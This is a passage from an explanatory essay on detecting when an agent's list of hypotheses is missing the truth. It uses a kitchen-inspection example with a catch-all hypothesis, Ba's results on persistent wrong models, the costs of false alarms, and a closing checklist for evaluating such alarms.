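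*Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes a test procedure from DARPA's SAIL-ON program in which the system gives one probability that an item belongs to an unknown class and another that the world has changed. The inspector needs the same distinction, because one odd dish may be an accident, while a faulty list affects every dish.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!*, the guide to the testing software, lists separate measures for correctly detected changes and false positives. The program's *Program Metrics* defines delay using only the changes that the system correctly detected. An alarm that caught contaminated strips at the second dish but missed every careless kitchen would therefore have an excellent delay, so the delay figure is misleading without the detection rate.

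### Faulty strips that look like a careless kitchen

Some missing hypotheses cannot be detected from the data. Suppose the kitchen is spotless and every dish is clean, but the strips turn positive at random on 20% of dishes. The careless-kitchen hypothesis then gives the results exactly their true probabilities. The catch-all's share falls from 1% to 0.2% after 100 dishes with 20 positives, and to 0.06% after 1,000 dishes with 200 positives. The inspector becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless and wrongly closes the restaurant.

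A different prediction for the catch-all wouldn't help, because a listed hypothesis already gives the true probabilities, and no prediction can do better than those on average. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models an agent whose fear that the true model is missing fades when a listed model explains past observations well. This is usually reasonable, but here the fear would fade even though the inspector was wrong.

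She needs another kind of observation, such as dipping a fresh strip in sterile water. The alarm will never prompt her to make it, so the office has to schedule checks regardless of the share. Suppose it checks the strips after one inspection in twenty, and that 3% of inspections involve strips with this fault. Over 2,000 inspections, the office would make 100 checks and have a 95% chance of finding the fault. At 5 units per check, the total would be 500 units, the same as for wrongly closing five restaurants.

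### A kitchen that infects 30% of its dishes

The data can also show signs of a missing hypothesis while the catch-all gains probability slowly or not at all. Suppose the true infection rate is 30%. If the catch-all gives every sequence of results the same probability, each positive multiplies its odds against the careless-kitchen hypothesis by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, and each negative multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. Ten dishes with three positives multiply the odds by 2.5³ × 0.625⁷, or 0.58. The catch-all therefore tends to lose probability relative to the careless-kitchen hypothesis as more dishes are tested, even though that hypothesis is false.

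Kleijn and van der Vaart show more generally that, under certain technical conditions, when the truth is not on the list, belief concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to it. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a result's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives it. For a true rate of 30%, the divergence is 0.028 for a 20% kitchen and 0.082 for a fair coin, which makes the same predictions as the equal-probability catch-all.

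The catch-all that averages over all rates does eventually win. After n dishes with k positives, it gives the exact sequence a probability of 1 ÷ [(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways in which k positives can fall among n dishes. The clean kitchen has become negligible by then, so A, the list's average likelihood, is half the careless kitchen's likelihood. For 230 dishes with 69 positives,

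x = 1 ÷ [231 × C(230, 69)] = 7.25 × 10⁻⁶³

A = 0.5 × 0.2⁶⁹ × 0.8¹⁶¹ = 7.37 × 10⁻⁶⁵

odds on the catch-all = (0.01 × x) ÷ (0.99 × A) = 0.99

This is a share of 49.8%, and the next few dishes take it past 50%.

| Dishes | Positives | Share if every sequence is equally probable | Share under the average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 15 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.009% | 3.7% |
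| 200 | 60 | 0.00004% | 31% |
| 230 | 69 | under 0.00001% | 50% |
| 300 | 90 | under 0.00001% | 86% |

The equal-probability share rises slightly at first only because the clean kitchen drops out, which halves the list's average likelihood.

The figure of 230 dishes assumes that exactly 30% of them test positive. In a real run, the number of positives typically falls within about seven of the expected 69. The catch-all's share of the probability would be under 4% with 62 positives and nearly 99% with 76, so the alarm could come much earlier or much later. Limiting the average to rates below 40% multiplies the probability the catch-all gives the results by 2.5, but the alarm still takes about 195 dishes because kitchens with rates of 20% and 30% produce similar results.

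### A noise setting that absorbs the surprise

A listed hypothesis can also be so flexible that it leaves nothing for the catch-all to explain. Suppose the inspector allows for imperfect strips by adding a noise setting, f, to both listed kitchens. It is the chance that a strip turns an uninfected dish positive, and she treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. A dish from a careless kitchen then tests positive with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × f. Averaging over f gives these likelihoods for five positives:

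careless kitchen: ∫₀¹ (0.2 + 0.8f)⁵ df = 0.208

clean kitchen: ∫₀¹ (0.01 + 0.99f)⁵ df = 0.168

The list's average likelihood is now 0.188, higher than the catch-all's 0.167. The catch-all's share falls from 1% to 0.89% after five positives and is still 0.89% after a hundred.

If the kitchen is filthy and infects every dish, the calculation could do real harm. It attributes the results to the strips, with f estimated at over 80%, and gives a 55% probability that the kitchen is careless and a 45% probability that it is clean. An inspector who looks only at those two probabilities may decide that the evidence is too weak and leave the restaurant open.

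She could limit the setting using the laboratory's records. If tests on past strips show that f never exceeds 5%, the catch-all's share after five positives is 86%, and the alarm sounds. She could also watch the setting and ask for help when it leaves its usual range. Bobu and colleagues' robot similarly treats an unusually low estimate of a person's rationality as a sign that the person's goal is missing from its list.

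### When a wrong model persists

An agent's actions can prevent it from collecting evidence against its model. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that relies on one model at a time but compares it with a rival. The agent switches when the Bayes factor in the rival's favour exceeds a threshold greater than 1, and it can later switch back. A model persists if there is some chance that the agent eventually settles on it forever.

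In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each period. Average sales are (effort + talent) × market demand, and an effort of e costs him e × (e + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best. He is certain of his talent, though he may be wrong, and estimates demand from his sales.

An overconfident artist believes that his talent is 2. At an effort of 1, his sales average 4, so he infers that demand is 4 ÷ 3. With demand that low, effort doesn't seem worthwhile to him, and he stops making any. His sales then average 2, which exactly fits a talent of 2 and a demand of 1. He earns 2 per period instead of 2.5, and nothing he observes contradicts his model. His estimate of demand hides his error about his talent, much as the noise setting hid the inspector's error.

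An underconfident artist, who believes that his talent is 0, eventually discovers the mistake. When his effort is 1, he infers a demand of 4 and raises his effort to 2. He then infers a demand of 3 and lowers his effort back to 1. His effort keeps changing in this way, and no single value of demand fits all his sales. If he also considers a model with the right talent, the evidence for that model eventually passes any threshold.

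Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every rival, including the truth, under two conditions. First, the model can lead the agent into a stable pattern of behaviour in which its predictions match the results exactly, though the agent may still be wrong about what other actions would produce. Second, the agent's prior within the model gives the settings that produce this match a probability greater than one divided by the switching threshold.

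If the threshold is 20, for instance, the artist must initially give a demand of 1 a probability above 5%. Suppose he gives it only 2%. By the time his model has learned that demand is 1, it will have given his sales about 1/50 of the probability given by a rival model that predicted them correctly from the start. The Bayes factor therefore approaches 50 and he switches. With a prior of 10%, the factor levels off at about 10, so he may never switch, although an unlucky run of sales before then could still push it past 20.

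An inspector who asks for help when x ÷ A reaches 20 follows nearly the same rule, with the catch-all as the rival. A better catch-all can't guarantee that her alarm will sound, because in Ba's setting even the true model may fail to replace the wrong one. Closing the restaurant also ends her supply of dishes, so she gets no further evidence that could show she was wrong.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, has a similar example about investors. Very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so may never learn that they are wrong, while very optimistic ones trade and gradually find out.

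In both versions, the agent never acts to find out which model is better. An artist who occasionally worked at an effort of 1 would sell 4 on average where his model predicts 3, and after enough of these trials he would abandon the model. Scheduled laboratory checks serve the same purpose for the inspector.

### Alarms about harmless errors

An alarm can correctly signal that the list is wrong even when the error doesn't affect the decision. For example, the inspector should close a kitchen whether it infects 20% or 30% of its dishes. If the rate is 30%, her alarm would sound after about 113 dishes at a 5% threshold, but the laboratory's answer would not change her decision.

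More data make this worse, since every listed rate is only approximate. If careless kitchens actually infect 22% of their dishes and an office pools results from many such kitchens, the catch-all's share would pass 50% after about 6,800 dishes.

Similarly, in one of the eight kinds of change in the smart-home test, extra sensors start working. Holder and colleagues point out that a system can detect this change from the data but loses no accuracy if it keeps using its old model. It could gain by retraining on the extra sensors, but it has no urgent need to ask for help. A test should therefore compare the agent's losses with and without help, as well as count the changes it detects.

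The catch-all can also raise false alarms if the inspector scores it by whichever infection rate fits the results best after the fact. Ba (2025), in *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, proves that if the rival can include every possible process and is scored by its best fit, even a correct model eventually loses, whatever the threshold. The best fit always matches some of the chance variation in the data, and with endless data this advantage eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Averaging over rates chosen in advance avoids the problem, because the limit on false alarms then applies.

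False alarms also take up the time of the people who answer them. Suppose the office makes 2,000 inspections of ten dishes each with a 5% threshold, and 1.6% of them, or 32, have an unlisted cause. The other 1,968 produce about 94 false alarms, at an average rate of 4.8%. Even if every unlisted cause sets off the alarm, about three in four alarms are false.

The 94 false requests cost 470 units at 5 units each, but their effect on the technicians' attention may matter more. If technicians come to expect nothing and examine the strips less carefully, they may find only half of the real problems, which would double the break-even threshold to 10%. A threshold that seems right when it is calculated can therefore become too low because of the requests it generates. How quickly this happens depends on the technicians, so the engineer has to measure it with the ones who will answer the requests.

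Raising the threshold to 50% cuts the false alarms to about four, but the alarm then misses more real problems, as the deletion test showed for the careless kitchen.

### A checklist for a proposed alarm

1. Did the designer fix the catch-all's starting share and prediction before seeing the data?
2. With each known truth deleted in turn, how often does the alarm sound, how late, and what has the agent done by then?
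3. Did somebody other than the designer choose the deleted truths and keep them secret?
4. With the truths restored, how often does the alarm sound under each listed hypothesis, including the rare ones?
5. Does any listed hypothesis have a setting loose enough to fit almost any data, and does anyone monitor it?
6. Does the agent sometimes make observations that could contradict its list, even when the share is low?
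7. Would the answer to a request change what the agent does, and can the people asked answer carefully every time?
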